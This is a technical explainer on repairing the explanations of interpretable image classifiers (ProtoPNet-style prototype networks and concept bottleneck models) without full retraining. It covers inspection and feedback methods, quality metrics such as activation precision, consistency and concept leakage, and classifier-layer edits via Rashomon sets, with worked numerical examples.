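# Updating the explanations of a trained interpretable model without full retraining

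## How interpretable image models work and which parts can be changed

An interpretable image classifier assigns images to classes and computes each prediction from parts that a person can inspect. Research on repairing these models after training focuses on two families. A prototype network compares patches of a new image with stored example patches, called prototypes, and adds up the similarities. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named properties of the image, such as wing colour, and then predicts the class from those properties alone. In both families, the explanation is part of the calculation. The model's explanation component consists of the prototypes or concepts and the weights that turn them into a prediction.

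An interpretable image model can still give poor explanations. A bird classifier may have a prototype that matches foliage instead of a bird, or it may get the wing colour wrong in every photograph taken in shade. Its owner can then retrain the whole model, which is slow, or change only some parts. But the parts depend on one another, so a changed part may no longer work well with the rest.

### The prototype network

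Most prototype networks descend from ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) designed in *This Looks Like That* to tell apart similar-looking classes such as bird species. An image passes through a feature extractor, then a prototype layer, then a classifier layer.

The feature extractor is a convolutional network, a stack of learned image filters. Chen and colleagues took the convolutional layers of standard networks such as VGG-16 and ResNet-34, already trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, and added two small layers on top. The resulting network turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid of 49 patch vectors. Each vector describes one patch of the photograph with 128, 256 or 512 numbers.

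A prototype is a vector of the same length. The prototype layer measures the squared distance d² between the prototype and each of the 49 patches and converts it into a similarity:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε keeps the similarity finite when the distance is zero. With ε = 0.0001 and natural logarithms, a patch at d² = 0.1 has a similarity of log(1.1 / 0.1001), about 2.40, and a patch at d² = 1 has log(2 / 1.0001), about 0.69. An exact match would reach 9.21, so most of the range of similarities corresponds to very short distances. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker matches a head prototype with a similarity of 6.499, which with this ε means a squared distance of roughly 0.0014. The network keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities for each prototype. Enlarging the whole grid of similarities to the size of the photograph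 gives the heat map that shows where the match is.

The classifier layer multiplies each prototype's similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each class. Suppose a class has two prototypes of its own, at squared distances 0.1 and 1 from their best patches, and that a third prototype belongs to another class and lies at 0.5, which gives a similarity of 1.10. With weights of 1 for the class's own prototypes and −0.5 for the foreign one, the class score is

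2.40 + 0.69 − 0.5 × 1.10 = 2.54

A softmax function then turns the scores of all classes into probabilities. The sum serves as the explanation because it shows that the first prototype supplies most of the score.

*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of this type of model, gives three reasons for calling ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: its decision layer is linear, its decision rests solely on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The architecture ensures the first two, but the third depends on training, so some prototypes may need repair afterward.

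### How training ties the parts together

Chen and colleagues train the network in stages, and they can go through the cycle more than once. They begin with gradient descent on the feature extractor and the prototypes together, while the classifier weights stay fixed. Every class receives ten prototypes, which makes 2,000 for 200 bird species. The weight from a prototype to its own class is 1 and the weight to every other class is −0.5. The quantity to minimise is

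cross-entropy + λ₁ · Clst + λ₂ · Sep

Cross-entropy penalises wrong classifications, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the other two terms. The clustering loss, Clst, is the smallest squared distance between any patch of a training image and any prototype of the image's class, averaged over all training images. Minimising it pulls at least one patch of every image close to a prototype of the right class. The separation loss, Sep, is the negative of the same average for prototypes of the wrong classes, so minimising it pushes patches away from them. The fixed weight of −0.5 also encourages this separation, because a patch that resembles a prototype of a wrong class lowers the score of the correct class.

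At this point a prototype is only a vector in the feature space, with no picture attached. Projection replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from any training image of the same class, and users see the corresponding region of that image as the prototype's picture. This step only requires a search through the training patches, without gradients.

Projection moves the prototypes, so it can alter predictions. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on this effect for images that the network classified correctly beforehand. Their main condition is that each prototype moves only a short way compared with its distance from the image's nearest patch. The score of the correct class then falls by at most m · log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), and no other score rises by more than that. Here m is the number of prototypes per class, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, helps determine how far the prototypes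 may move. The prediction does not change if the top score leads by at least twice this amount. This guarantee is rather loose. With ten prototypes per class, the limit stays above 10 · log 2, about 6.9, however little the prototypes move, so the guarantee covers only images whose top score leads by about 14 or more. It also does not cover swapping a prototype for a patch from a quite different part of the feature space, which many repairs require.

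Training ends with the classifier layer. The feature extractor and the prototypes stay fixed while an optimiser adjusts the classifier weights to minimise cross-entropy plus a penalty on the absolute size of every weight between a prototype and a class other than its own. The penalty drives those weights from −0.5 towards zero, which would raise the class score in the example above from 2.54 to 3.09. Chen and colleagues want to avoid negative weights because they lead the model to assign a bird to one species because it lacks the look of another. The problem is convex, so the optimiser can't get stuck in a false minimum.

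ProtoPNet loses little accuracy by being interpretable. On cropped bird photographs, it scored between 76.1% and 80.2%, depending on the feature extractor. It beat the ordinary classifier built on the same extractor in two of six cases and fell at most 3.5 percentage points behind in the others.

After projection, a prototype equals the feature extractor's output on one particular patch. If the feature extractor later changes, that patch produces a new vector but the stored prototype stays the same, so the picture of the patch no longer shows exactly what the network compares. Projecting again restores the match, possibly with a different picture.

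### The concept bottleneck model

In the second family, the intermediate quantities are named concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) write the model as f(g(x)) in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. The concept predictor g turns an image x into a list of concept values, and the label predictor f, this family's classifier layer, turns that list into a class. The image influences the prediction only through this list, hence the name "bottleneck". Training requires images with both concept and class labels.

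For bird identification, Koh and colleagues built g from Inception-v3, another network trained on ImageNet, and gave it 112 outputs for concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. They used a single linear layer for f. With 200 species, that layer has 22,400 weights, each of which sets how much one concept counts for or against one species.

They compared three ways of fitting the two halves:

- In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels and never sees the output of g until the model is in use.
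- In sequential training, g comes first, and f then learns from the values that g predicts.
- In joint training, both learn at once from a weighted sum of the class loss and the concept loss.

On the bird data, independent and sequential training gave class errors of 24.0% and 24.3%. Joint training gave 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network without concept supervision. Concept errors were between 3.1% and 3.4% for all three training methods. Joint training has a lower class error because it lets g adjust its concept predictions slightly to improve classification.

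The choice of training method affects later repairs because, after sequential or joint training, f has adapted to the values that g produces, including the mistakes. Correcting g changes the input to f, so f may need correcting too. For this reason, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) update the two halves one after the other in *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models*.

Lin and colleagues also explain that f is usually linear so that people can trace how each concept affects the label. If the value for "black wing" is 0.9 and its weight for a species is 2, the concept adds 1.8 to that species' score, whatever the values of the other concepts. In a network with hidden layers, the effect of one concept can depend on all the others, so its contribution can't be calculated this way.

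Making f linear is a convention, and it may have a drawback. Koh and colleagues also graded the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical concepts, using a small three-layer network for f. A linear f was about as accurate, but it improved less when people corrected the concept values by hand, for reasons the researchers could not explain.

### Correcting one image and changing the model

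Concept bottleneck models are best known for letting users correct predicted concepts by hand. In a test-time intervention, a user looks at the predicted concepts for one image, overwrites a wrong value, and has f recompute the class. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predictions with the true values from the dataset. On the x-rays, correcting two concepts per image reduced the root mean square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity scale from 0 to 3.

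Correcting concepts was more complicated in the bird model, because after sequential or joint training f takes raw scores as input rather than yes-or-no values. Koh and colleagues set the score of a corrected concept to the 5th or 95th percentile of its values in training. They also corrected related concepts together, since a user who knows the wing colour knows the answer for every wing colour on the list.

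An intervention can increase a model's error. One joint model for the x-rays, trained with very little weight on the concept loss, had slightly higher error after the true concept values replaced its predicted ones. Its predicted values no longer matched the concepts they were named after, and f had been trained to use those mismatched values.

An intervention does not change the model's weights, so the next image with the same fault will need the same correction. Lin and colleagues point out that the flaw in the concept predictor persists until someone changes the predictor itself. Such an update applies automatically to all later images, including ones that the model used to get right, so it needs a kind of checking that a single correction does not. Koh and colleagues ended their paper by asking how a model might learn from interventions and avoid similar mistakes.

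### What an update can move

People judge every shortcut against full retraining, which means going back to the starting weights and training on the revised data or with the revised objective. The starting weights are seldom all random, because the feature extractor has normally been pretrained on ImageNet. If an expert has corrected some concept labels, full retraining fits a new concept predictor to all the labels, including the corrected ones, and then fits a new label predictor to its output.

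Retraining takes considerable computation. In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) used 72 GPU hours to obtain one good ProtoPNet for each combination of dataset and feature extractor. That figure covers a search over many training settings, and a single run with known settings would take less. But a new objective may well need new settings, and users rarely find every fault in one round. Donnelly and colleagues estimate that even a few rounds of feedback and retraining could take days or weeks.

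The cheaper alternatives differ in which parts of the model they move.

**Classifier weights only.** The feature extractor and the prototypes or concepts stay as they are. Each training image then reduces to a fixed list of numbers (2,000 similarities for ProtoPNet on birds) that can be calculated once and stored. Refitting the weights is the same convex problem as in the original training. For example, suppose the prototype with similarity 2.40 in the earlier example turns out to show foliage. Setting its weight to zero cuts the class score from 2.54 to 0.14, so the other weights have to make up the difference. Donnelly and colleagues, who search among many classifier layers of nearly equal quality, show a case in which removing one prototype roughly doubled the weight of another. Changing the weights cannot add a prototype for the right part of the bird if none of the remaining ones captures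 it.

**Prototypes or concepts.** The owner replaces a bad prototype with a better patch, corrects concept labels, or adds or deletes a concept. This can add evidence that the model lacked, but the rest of the model still fits the old version. In *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining*, Li, Netzorg and colleagues (2023) found that test accuracy dropped when they improved only the prototypes. They attributed the drop to a mismatch between the new prototypes and the existing features and classifier layer, which they removed by training the model further (realignment). Deleting a concept from a concept bottleneck model raises a similar problem, because g loses an output and f loses an input.

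**Small added blocks** are trainable layers that the owner inserts into the feature extractor while keeping the original weights frozen. They add few parameters, and removing them restores the old model. Training them saves less computation than the parameter count suggests, because gradients must still pass back through every layer between the output and the block. The blocks also change the features of all images, so stored prototypes no longer exactly match their source patches, just as they would if the original weights had changed.

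**The whole network** can be trained further from its current weights. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022) do this in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, adding loss terms that reflect a user's verdicts on the prototypes. Because every weight can change, this kind of update can correct faults in the features themselves. It still takes a lot of computation, since each step sends images forward and gradients backward through the full network, as in the original training. Any saving comes from needing fewer steps. When Donnelly and colleagues compared ways of removing up to 100 prototypes one after another, they measured this method at only four points because it took so long to run.

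*B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes an ordinary pretrained classifier into an interpretable one, and *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (Tan, Zhou and Chen, 2024) splits the last layer of an ordinary classifier into prototypes without retraining it. Both solve a different task from these updates, because they start from a model with no explanation component to repair.

### The bird photographs behind most of the evidence

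Most experiments on these updates use CUB-200-2011, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Wah, Branson and colleagues collected the images from Flickr and had workers on Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing service, filter and annotate them (*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*). Most species have 60 photographs. The usual split, listed in TensorFlow's dataset catalogue, has 5,994 images for training, about 30 per species, and 5,794 for testing. The training set is small by current standards, which helps explain why researchers start from a pretrained feature extractor.

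The dataset is unusually convenient for work on explanations because every photograph is annotated with a box around the bird, the positions of 15 body parts, and 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups such as belly colour. Researchers can use the boxes and part positions to check whether a prototype responds to the bird or to its surroundings, and they can use the attributes as concepts.

The attribute labels are noisy, however. Koh and colleagues point out that each one came from a single crowdworker with no expertise in birds, and that one worker may call a belly red where another calls it rufous. They took a majority vote within each species, gave every training image of the species the same values, and kept only attributes present in at least ten species, which reduced 312 attributes to 112 concepts. The vote removes a lot of noise, but it also erases real differences between males and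 females or adults and young. When the vote is wrong, the label is wrong for the whole species, so a correction in this version of the data affects dozens of images at once.

Accuracy on CUB-200-2011 also depends on whether researchers crop the photographs to the bounding box. Chen and colleagues report 78.0%, 80.2% and 80.1% for three ProtoPNets on cropped images, and 72.7%, 74.4% and 75.7% for networks with the same feature extractors on full images. Cropping also removes much of the background, so prototypes have fewer chances to match leaves or sky.

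Caltech, which hosts the dataset, warns that some of its images also appear in ImageNet. Pretraining on ImageNet may therefore have included some of the test images, so absolute accuracies may be somewhat too high. Comparisons of the same model before and after an update should be less affected, since both versions start from the same pretraining.

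## Finding faulty explanations and measuring their quality

Before changing a model, its owner has to find which explanations are wrong and choose a measure that should improve when the update works. Faulty prototypes are easier to find than faulty concepts because a prototype comes with a picture, while a concept usually comes only with a name.

### Inspecting the prototypes

Judging a prototype takes more than one image, because a prototype whose source patch shows a wing against the sky may match other wings or other skies. Bontempelli and colleagues therefore retrieve the training images that activate each prototype most (five per bird prototype and ten per chest x-ray prototype) and mark where each match occurs. A person then decides what the marked regions have in common.

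Some prototypes match the background. In Bontempelli and colleagues' test on five bird species, an uncorrected ProtoPNet had learned prototypes of branches for two species and of sky for a third. A background patch is a confound if it tends to appear with the class in the training data, as sea does with some seabirds. Confounds can also come from how an image was made, such as the annotations and traces of equipment in the x-ray data. Whether a feature is a confound can depend on the class. Snow is a fair reason to label a scene "winter" but a poor reason to label an animal "wolf".

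Other prototypes stay on the bird but mix its body parts. One may cover both the head and the wing in the same photograph, while another may match the head in one photograph and the belly in the next. A user can find the second kind of error only by comparing several images. Duplicate prototypes are also easy to overlook because each looks fine alone. When two prototypes of a class show the same patch, the model counts the same evidence twice.

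Spotting background patches takes little skill. For each round of inspection, Bontempelli and colleagues recruited ten lay people through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific and asked them whether each highlighted patch covered part of the bird or almost nothing but background. Participants took six seconds per image on average and agreed with one another 96% of the time. The researchers treated a patch as a confound when 80% of the participants called it background.

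However, the job involved only 50 images (five species, two prototypes per species and five images per prototype), or about five minutes per person. At the same pace, one person would need almost 17 hours for the 2,000 prototypes of a standard ProtoPNet. The question also covered only background, so it would not have exposed mixed body parts or duplicates. For the x-rays, the researchers inspected the prototypes themselves and marked only obvious faults, such as regions outside the body, whereas deciding which part of a lung matters would take a specialist.

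An owner can save time by inspecting the most suspicious classes first. Bontempelli and colleagues trained one network on birds with the background removed and another on full photographs, then tested both on birds pasted onto the backgrounds of other species. They inspected the species for which the two networks' scores differed most. One round of inspection may not be enough, because a corrected network can learn a new confound. In the bird test, sea appeared as a confound for one species only after the first correction.

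### Three forms of feedback

The simplest way for a user to give feedback is to choose whether to keep or forget a prototype. When a user rejects a match in Bontempelli and colleagues' system, the software cuts out the box that holds 95% of the prototype's activation and stores its features as a forbidden example, either for one class or for all. The user can mark good matches to keep in the same way. One click can correct many images, since a blue square stamped on the training photographs, for example, is irrelevant wherever it appears. But the user has only these two options, so they can't indicate that a prototype is acceptable but could be better.

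A rating from 1 to 5 can measure the quality of an explanation. Li and colleagues told their raters to first score how much of the highlighted region overlaps the bird, then add or subtract a point if the body part is especially characteristic or uninformative. They report more success with this scale than with other forms of feedback, and they credit the scoring rule with reducing disagreement between raters. However, a rating does not identify the fault. A prototype could score 2 because it highlights leaves or an uninformative part of the belly, so an update based on ratings can favour better prototypes but can't tell which features to avoid.

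A pixel mask marks which pixels of an image are relevant. Masks give the most detail and take the most work, and each applies only to the image it was drawn on. Bontempelli and colleagues compared masks with verdicts, using photographs to which they had added coloured squares as confounds. With three masks, IAIA-BL, a method that penalises activation outside the mask, did not improve on an uncorrected network, whereas their own method matched a network trained on clean photographs after only three squares had been rejected.

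### A reward model built from ratings

Rating every prototype on every image would mean rating almost 12 million pairs, since there are 2,000 prototypes and 5,994 training photographs. Li and colleagues instead collected ratings for 700 image-prototype pairs and trained a network, called a reward model, to predict the rest. Six workers on Mechanical Turk scored each pair, and the average became its rating. The researchers trained the model on 500 of the rated pairs and tested it on the other 200.

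They trained the reward model on comparisons showing which of two rated pairs had the higher rating, rather than on the ratings themselves. They left out comparisons where the ratings differed by less than half a point, which gave 49,000 comparisons for training and 14,000 for testing. The model has two branches, both built from the standard image network ResNet-50. One receives the photograph and the other the prototype's heat map, and a final layer combines their outputs into a reward r between 0 and 1.

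The Bradley-Terry formula turns two rewards into the probability that people prefer item A to item B:

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Training minimises −log P for the item with the higher rating. The average reward of one of Li and colleagues' networks rose from 0.46 before their update to 0.67 after it. For these two rewards, the formula gives 1.954 / (1.954 + 1.584), or about 55%, so a visible improvement in average reward corresponds to a preference only slightly above chance.

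The 55% is partly a result of the reward scale. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the largest possible difference is 1, for which the formula gives 73%. It can't give a higher probability even where all six raters agree, so 55% probably understates how often people would prefer the better prototype. The formula also depends only on the difference between rewards, which makes percentage changes hard to interpret. Li and colleagues report that their update raised the average reward by 27.66%, from 0.47 to 0.60. If every reward were 0.2 higher, the preferences would stay the same, but the rise would be 19%.

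On the test comparisons, the reward model picked the item with the higher rating 90.09% of the time. This is a good result for 500 ratings, but all 14,000 comparisons come from the same 200 rated pairs, so they provide much less evidence than 14,000 independent comparisons would. Leaving out near-ties also makes the test easier.

Li and colleagues repeated the procedure with fewer ratings. They then used each reward model to update an ensemble of six ProtoPNets, which had an accuracy of 82.92% before any update.

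| Rated pairs used for training | Reward model accuracy (%) | Classification accuracy after the update (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69.50 | 77.69 |
| 200 | 77.34 | 80.15 |
| 300 | 83.27 | 83.06 |
| 400 | 88.67 | 84.03 |
| 500 | 90.09 | 84.37 |

They conclude that about 300 ratings may be enough. But with 300, the gain over the original group is 0.14 percentage points, less than the reported standard deviation of 0.28. So 300 is roughly where the update stops doing harm, and 400 is a safer target. With six raters per pair, 400 ratings require 2,400 individual judgements, plus some for testing. A new kind of image requires a new set of ratings. Li and colleagues trained a separate reward model for photographs of cars, and its rewards are not comparable with those for birds.

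### Activation precision

Activation precision measures how much of a prototype's match lies on the relevant object. It needs a mask for each test image, with m = 1 for pixels on the object and m = 0 elsewhere. The calculation keeps the 5% of pixels with the highest activation in the prototype's heat map, about 2,500 in an image of 224 by 224. In the original form, which Bontempelli and colleagues took from IAIA-BL, the score for one image is

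(number of kept pixels on the object) / (number of kept pixels)

The final score is the average over all images. Bontempelli and colleagues objected that this treats a barely activated pixel like a strongly activated one, so it undervalues a correction that has moved most of the activation onto the object. In their version, each kept pixel counts in proportion to its activation a:

(sum of m · a over the kept pixels) / (sum of a over the kept pixels)

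Suppose the calculation keeps ten pixels, six on the bird with an activation of 5 each and four on a branch with an activation of 2 each. The original form gives 6/10, or 60%. The weighted form gives 30/38, or 79%. A comparison before and after an update therefore has to use the same form throughout. Li and colleagues use the weighted form.

Activation precision is good at detecting background prototypes but cannot detect most other faults. A prototype that activates on the head in some photographs and the belly in others scores 100% as long as it stays on the bird, and so do ten copies of the same head prototype. The score also depends on the object's size. If the bird fills 40% of the photograph, a heat map placed at random will score about 40% on average, so cropping the photographs closer to the bird raises the score even if the prototypes don't change. Activation precision also requires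 object masks, so Li and colleagues could not calculate it for their car photographs.

### Consistency and stability

Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, proposed two scores that measure whether a prototype keeps to one body part. For both, they use the part positions annotated in CUB-200-2011. In each test image of the prototype's class, they place a 72-by-72-pixel box around the point of highest activation and list which of the 15 annotated parts fall inside.

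A prototype counts as consistent if its box contains the same part in at least 80% of those images. With 30 test images, a prototype whose box contains the beak in 25 of them passes (83%), and one whose most frequent part appears in only 23 fails (77%). The consistency score is the share of prototypes that pass.

The stability score is the share of images for which the list stays exactly the same after random noise (standard deviation 0.2) is added, averaged over all prototypes.

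Depending on which of five feature extractors it used, only 15.1% to 31.6% of ProtoPNet's prototypes were consistent, while its stability was between 53.8% and 60.4%. Huang and colleagues conclude that most of its prototypes are not interpretable. They also found that species with a larger share of consistent prototypes tended to have higher test accuracy. Better prototypes might therefore improve classification, although some species may simply be easier both to classify and to represent with consistent prototypes.

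Both scores can misjudge prototypes. The box covers about a tenth of a 224 by 224 image, so a prototype that matches the branch under a bird's feet can pass as a consistent foot prototype. Parts that are out of sight count as absent, which penalises prototypes for parts that are often hidden. A prototype fixed on the sky can get a perfect stability score, because its list of parts is empty both with and without noise. Duplicate prototypes also pass. Because consistency is the share of prototypes that pass, deleting those that fail raises the score without improving the rest. Tan and colleagues, who use both scores for their own networks, note that their lead over other methods grows with the number of prototypes per class, so comparisons should account for that number.

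The measures can give conflicting results for the same type of network. The table combines Huang and colleagues' results for uncorrected ProtoPNets with those of Li and colleagues.

| Feature extractor | Consistency (%) | Stability (%) | Activation precision (%) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 15.1 | 53.8 | 85.63 | 0.40 |
| DenseNet-161 | 21.2 | 58.2 | 82.56 | 0.48 |
| DenseNet-121 | 24.9 | 58.9 | 66.22 | 0.48 |
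| VGG-19 | 31.6 | 60.4 | 63.12 | 0.46 |

Ranking the extractors by activation precision gives the exact reverse of ranking them by consistency. Four are too few to establish a rule, and each group trained its own networks. Still, an owner who looked only at activation precision would choose ResNet-34, which has the least consistent prototypes and the lowest average reward. Li and colleagues explain that activation precision uses only the top 5% of pixels, whereas people, and the reward model trained on their ratings, respond to the much larger area that the heat map shows in warm colours.

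### Why an update needs a separate judge

A reward model can guide an update as well as measure quality. Li and colleagues' update, R3, uses one to accept or reject candidate prototypes, so the average reward will almost certainly rise. Some candidates pass because they are good and others because the reward model overrates them, and the search can't distinguish between them. The reward model's 90.09% accuracy offers limited reassurance because it was measured on a random sample of rated pairs, while the search selects patches with high rewards.

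The owner therefore needs at least one measure that played no part in the update. Li and colleagues report activation precision for this purpose, and it also rose, from 73.22% to 86.83% on average. This is good evidence that the prototypes moved onto the birds, but it does not show whether each prototype keeps to one body part or whether some duplicate others. The reward model has the same weaknesses. Its raters saw one image at a time, so it does not account for differences between images, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that several prototypes ended up on the same part of a photograph. Consistency scores would test whether a prototype keeps to one body part, and counting distinct patches would reveal duplicates. New ratings of the updated prototypes would show whether the reward model's scores still match people's judgments.

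People's ratings are also an imperfect standard. As Li and colleagues note, a network may classify by texture or contrast, which can be valid evidence even if it makes little sense to a rater. A reward model trained on such ratings will give low scores to prototypes that represent these features.

### Concept accuracy and leakage

The obvious way to check a concept bottleneck model's explanations is to measure concept accuracy, which is how often the predicted concepts match the labels. Plain accuracy can be misleadingly high when concepts are rare. If one bird in ten has a red belly, a predictor that always predicts "no" is right 90% of the time. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on images with the concept and the accuracy on images without it, so the same predictor gets 50%.

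Even an accurate concept predictor may pass on information that the concept's name does not cover, which is called leakage. Suppose two species both have black wings, and the predictor gives "black wing" a value of 0.95 for one species and 0.80 for the other. Both values correctly mean "yes", but the label predictor can use the difference to tell the species apart. The explanation then attributes the decision to black wings, even though both species have them. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage is hard to detect because it does not directly reduce accuracy.

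Several recent measures compare the predicted concepts with the true ones. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) introduced two scores based on mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

- Concepts-task leakage is the extra information that a predicted concept carries about the class, compared with the concept's true value.
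- Interconcept leakage is the extra information that two predicted concepts carry about each other, compared with their true values.

In the two-species example, the true value of "black wing" is always "yes", so it carries no information about which species is present. If the species are equally common, the predicted value carries one bit of information about the species, all of which is leakage.

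A low score is not always a good sign. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both scores for four types of concept model. The ordinary concept bottleneck model had a concepts-task leakage of 0.0523, and a variant called ECBM had 0.0017. But ECBM predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts, so its class predictions don't depend on hidden information in the concepts. Each figure comes from a single training run.

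*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead defines leakage as the amount by which a model's classification accuracy exceeds the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts. If two equally common species share every concept, the true concepts allow at most 50% accuracy, so a model that reaches 70% has a leakage of 20 points. This measure is easy to understand but may not work on the usual version of the bird data, where every image of a species has the same concept labels. If no two species have identical labels, the true concepts identify every species, so the best achievable accuracy is 100% and the measure cannot detect any leakage.

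*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* proposes a test that should be more sensitive. The test ranks the concepts by how closely their true values correlate with the class and starts with the least relevant. It trains one simple classifier on the true values of these concepts and another on the predicted values. If the second classifier does much better, the predicted values carry information about the class that the true values lack.

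Leakage also affects repairs, because replacing predicted concept values with the true ones removes the leaked information. This may be why correcting the concepts increased the error of one knee x-ray model. If accuracy drops after an owner corrects the concept labels, the cause may therefore be the lost information rather than a bad correction. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to round each predicted concept to yes or no before it reaches the label predictor. In the example above, 0.95 and 0.80 both become "yes", so the difference is lost. However, rounding does not ensure that the model uses the wing to predict "black wing", since it could still use the background where such birds usually live.

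### Giving each concept a picture

*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot et al., 2026) adds prototypes to a concept bottleneck model to check what a concept means. The model cuts an image into parts and matches each part with the most similar prototype. It then assigns that prototype's concepts to the part, and an ordinary label predictor predicts the class from these concepts.

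A user can inspect the result in a concept alignment table. Each row shows a prototype's picture beside its list of concepts, for example a face with "bangs, blond hair, wavy hair", and the user checks whether the picture shows those concepts. The table can also be read by concept to get an explicit definition of each one. If only two prototypes have the concept "red", the model treats a part as red exactly when it matches one of those two. In the table for celebrity faces, the prototypes for brown hair show different hairstyles, which suggests that hairstyle does not matter for that concept.

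Two steps in training keep each prototype's picture faithful to what the prototype represents. The model calculates each prototype's features from its picture, so a prototype can't contain information that the picture lacks. Halfway through training, the model also projects the prototypes onto real image parts. It uses yes-or-no values for concepts to prevent the leakage that graded values allow.

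Colamonaco and colleagues used deliberately wrong concept labels in training to test whether the table helps with repairs. For images of two coloured digits, some prototypes then showed one digit but had the label of another. Without further training, removing those prototypes raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled test images from 92.9% to 96.9%, and relabelling them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%.

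The added prototypes reduced accuracy only slightly. On the bird data, the model reached 90.0% balanced concept accuracy and 63.4% class accuracy, compared with 89.9% and 63.6% for an ordinary concept bottleneck model. On the celebrity faces, concept accuracy fell from 81.3% to 78.5%. More prototypes improve accuracy but give the user more rows to check.

The table makes the check look more complete than it is. The user can confirm that a picture shows a black wing, but a neural network still determines which new images resemble that picture, and it may match them on other features. On the bird data, the researchers did not cut the photographs into parts, so each prototype shows a whole scene. A row labelled "black wing" may then match new photographs because of the wing, the rest of the bird or the water behind it.

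## Removing or reweighting explanations in the classifier layer

Changing only the weights of the classifier layer is the least computationally demanding way to deal with a bad prototype or concept. The simplest edit is to set a rejected prototype's weights to zero and leave all other weights unchanged.

Setting a prototype's classifier weights to zero takes almost no computation and stops the prototype from affecting any prediction. But the prototype's class then loses part of its score, so the model will assign some images of that class to another class. Donnelly and colleagues found that validation accuracy fell by 6.4 percentage points when users removed about 81 of a network's 1,509 prototypes this way.

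Refitting the layer lets the remaining prototypes make up for the lost score. One version keeps the rejected prototype in the layer but adds to the training loss an L1 penalty, equal to a constant times the sum of the absolute values of the prototype's weights. The penalty pushes those weights towards zero, but a prototype that reduces the classification loss enough will keep some of its weight. In tests by Donnelly and colleagues, the leftover weight grew with the number of prototypes they tried to remove.

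A stricter version deletes the prototype from the layer and refits all the other weights. This guarantees that the prototype is gone and gives the best weights for the training data without it. However, the owner must wait for the refit to finish before learning how much the removal hurt the model's performance.

### The set of acceptable classifier layers

Donnelly and colleagues designed Proto-RSet to give the same certainty within seconds and to warn the user when a removal would do too much damage. Their method describes the Rashomon set, which is the set of all classifier layers that are nearly as good as the best one. When a user rejects a prototype, the software searches this set for a layer that does not use it.

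Finding the Rashomon set of a whole ProtoPNet is not feasible, because the loss depends on millions of weights in a complicated way. If the feature extractor and prototypes are fixed, however, the loss L depends only on the classifier weights w. Donnelly and colleagues define L as cross-entropy plus a small penalty on the size of the weights. The problem is convex, as in the last stage of ProtoPNet's training, so gradient descent can find the minimum, w*.

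Near w*, a second-order expansion approximates the loss:

L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

The expansion has no first-order term because the slope is zero at the lowest point. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its diagonal entries measure how fast the loss rises when one weight changes alone, and the other entries measure how changes in two weights interact.

The owner then sets the highest acceptable loss, θ. A layer is acceptable if

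½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*) ≤ θ − L(w*)

The right-hand side is the slack, the extra loss that the owner will tolerate. Donnelly and colleagues usually set θ to 1.1 times the lowest loss, so the slack is 10% of that loss. The weights that satisfy this condition form an ellipsoid centred on w*. It extends furthest in the directions where changing the weights raises the loss least.

Removing prototype j means requiring its weight to be zero. The layers that meet this requirement form a plane, which either intersects the ellipsoid of acceptable layers or misses it. If it intersects, every point in the intersection is an acceptable layer that doesn't use the prototype. The intersection is itself an ellipsoid with one dimension fewer, so the user can remove further prototypes in the same way. If the plane misses the ellipsoid, every acceptable layer uses the prototype, and the software rejects the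 removal.

Minimising the approximate loss on the plane gives the lowest possible cost of removing prototype j:

(w*ⱼ)² / (2 (H⁻¹)ⱼⱼ)

Here (H⁻¹)ⱼⱼ is the prototype's diagonal entry in the inverse of H, and it is large when other prototypes can substitute for it. Removing the prototype therefore increases the loss more when it has a large weight and few substitutes.

### A worked example with two prototypes

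Take a layer with two weights, w* = (1.0, 0.5), and the Hessian

H = [[4, 2], [2, 4]]

If the first weight changes by a and the second by b, the loss rises by

½ (4a² + 4ab + 4b²) = 2a² + 2ab + 2b²

The user wants to remove the second prototype, so b must be −0.5. Plain zeroing leaves the first weight unchanged (a = 0), and the damage is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. If a can also change, the damage is 2a² − a + 0.5, which reaches its minimum of 0.375 at a = 0.25. The best removal therefore raises the first weight from 1.0 to 1.25 and does a quarter less damage than plain zeroing.

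With a slack of 0.5, Proto-RSet allows the removal because 0.375 is within the limit. The first weight can then be anywhere between 1.0 and 1.5. With a slack of 0.2, every acceptable layer gives the second prototype a weight between about 0.13 and 0.87. Zero is outside this range, so Proto-RSet does not allow the removal.

A penalised refit can fail to remove a prototype. In the same example, suppose the penalty is 0.6 times the absolute value of the second weight. The total of loss and penalty is then lowest at weights of 1.1 and 0.3, so the "removed" prototype keeps 60% of its original weight. The penalty factor would have to reach 1.5 to bring the weight to zero, and the owner can't know this threshold in advance.

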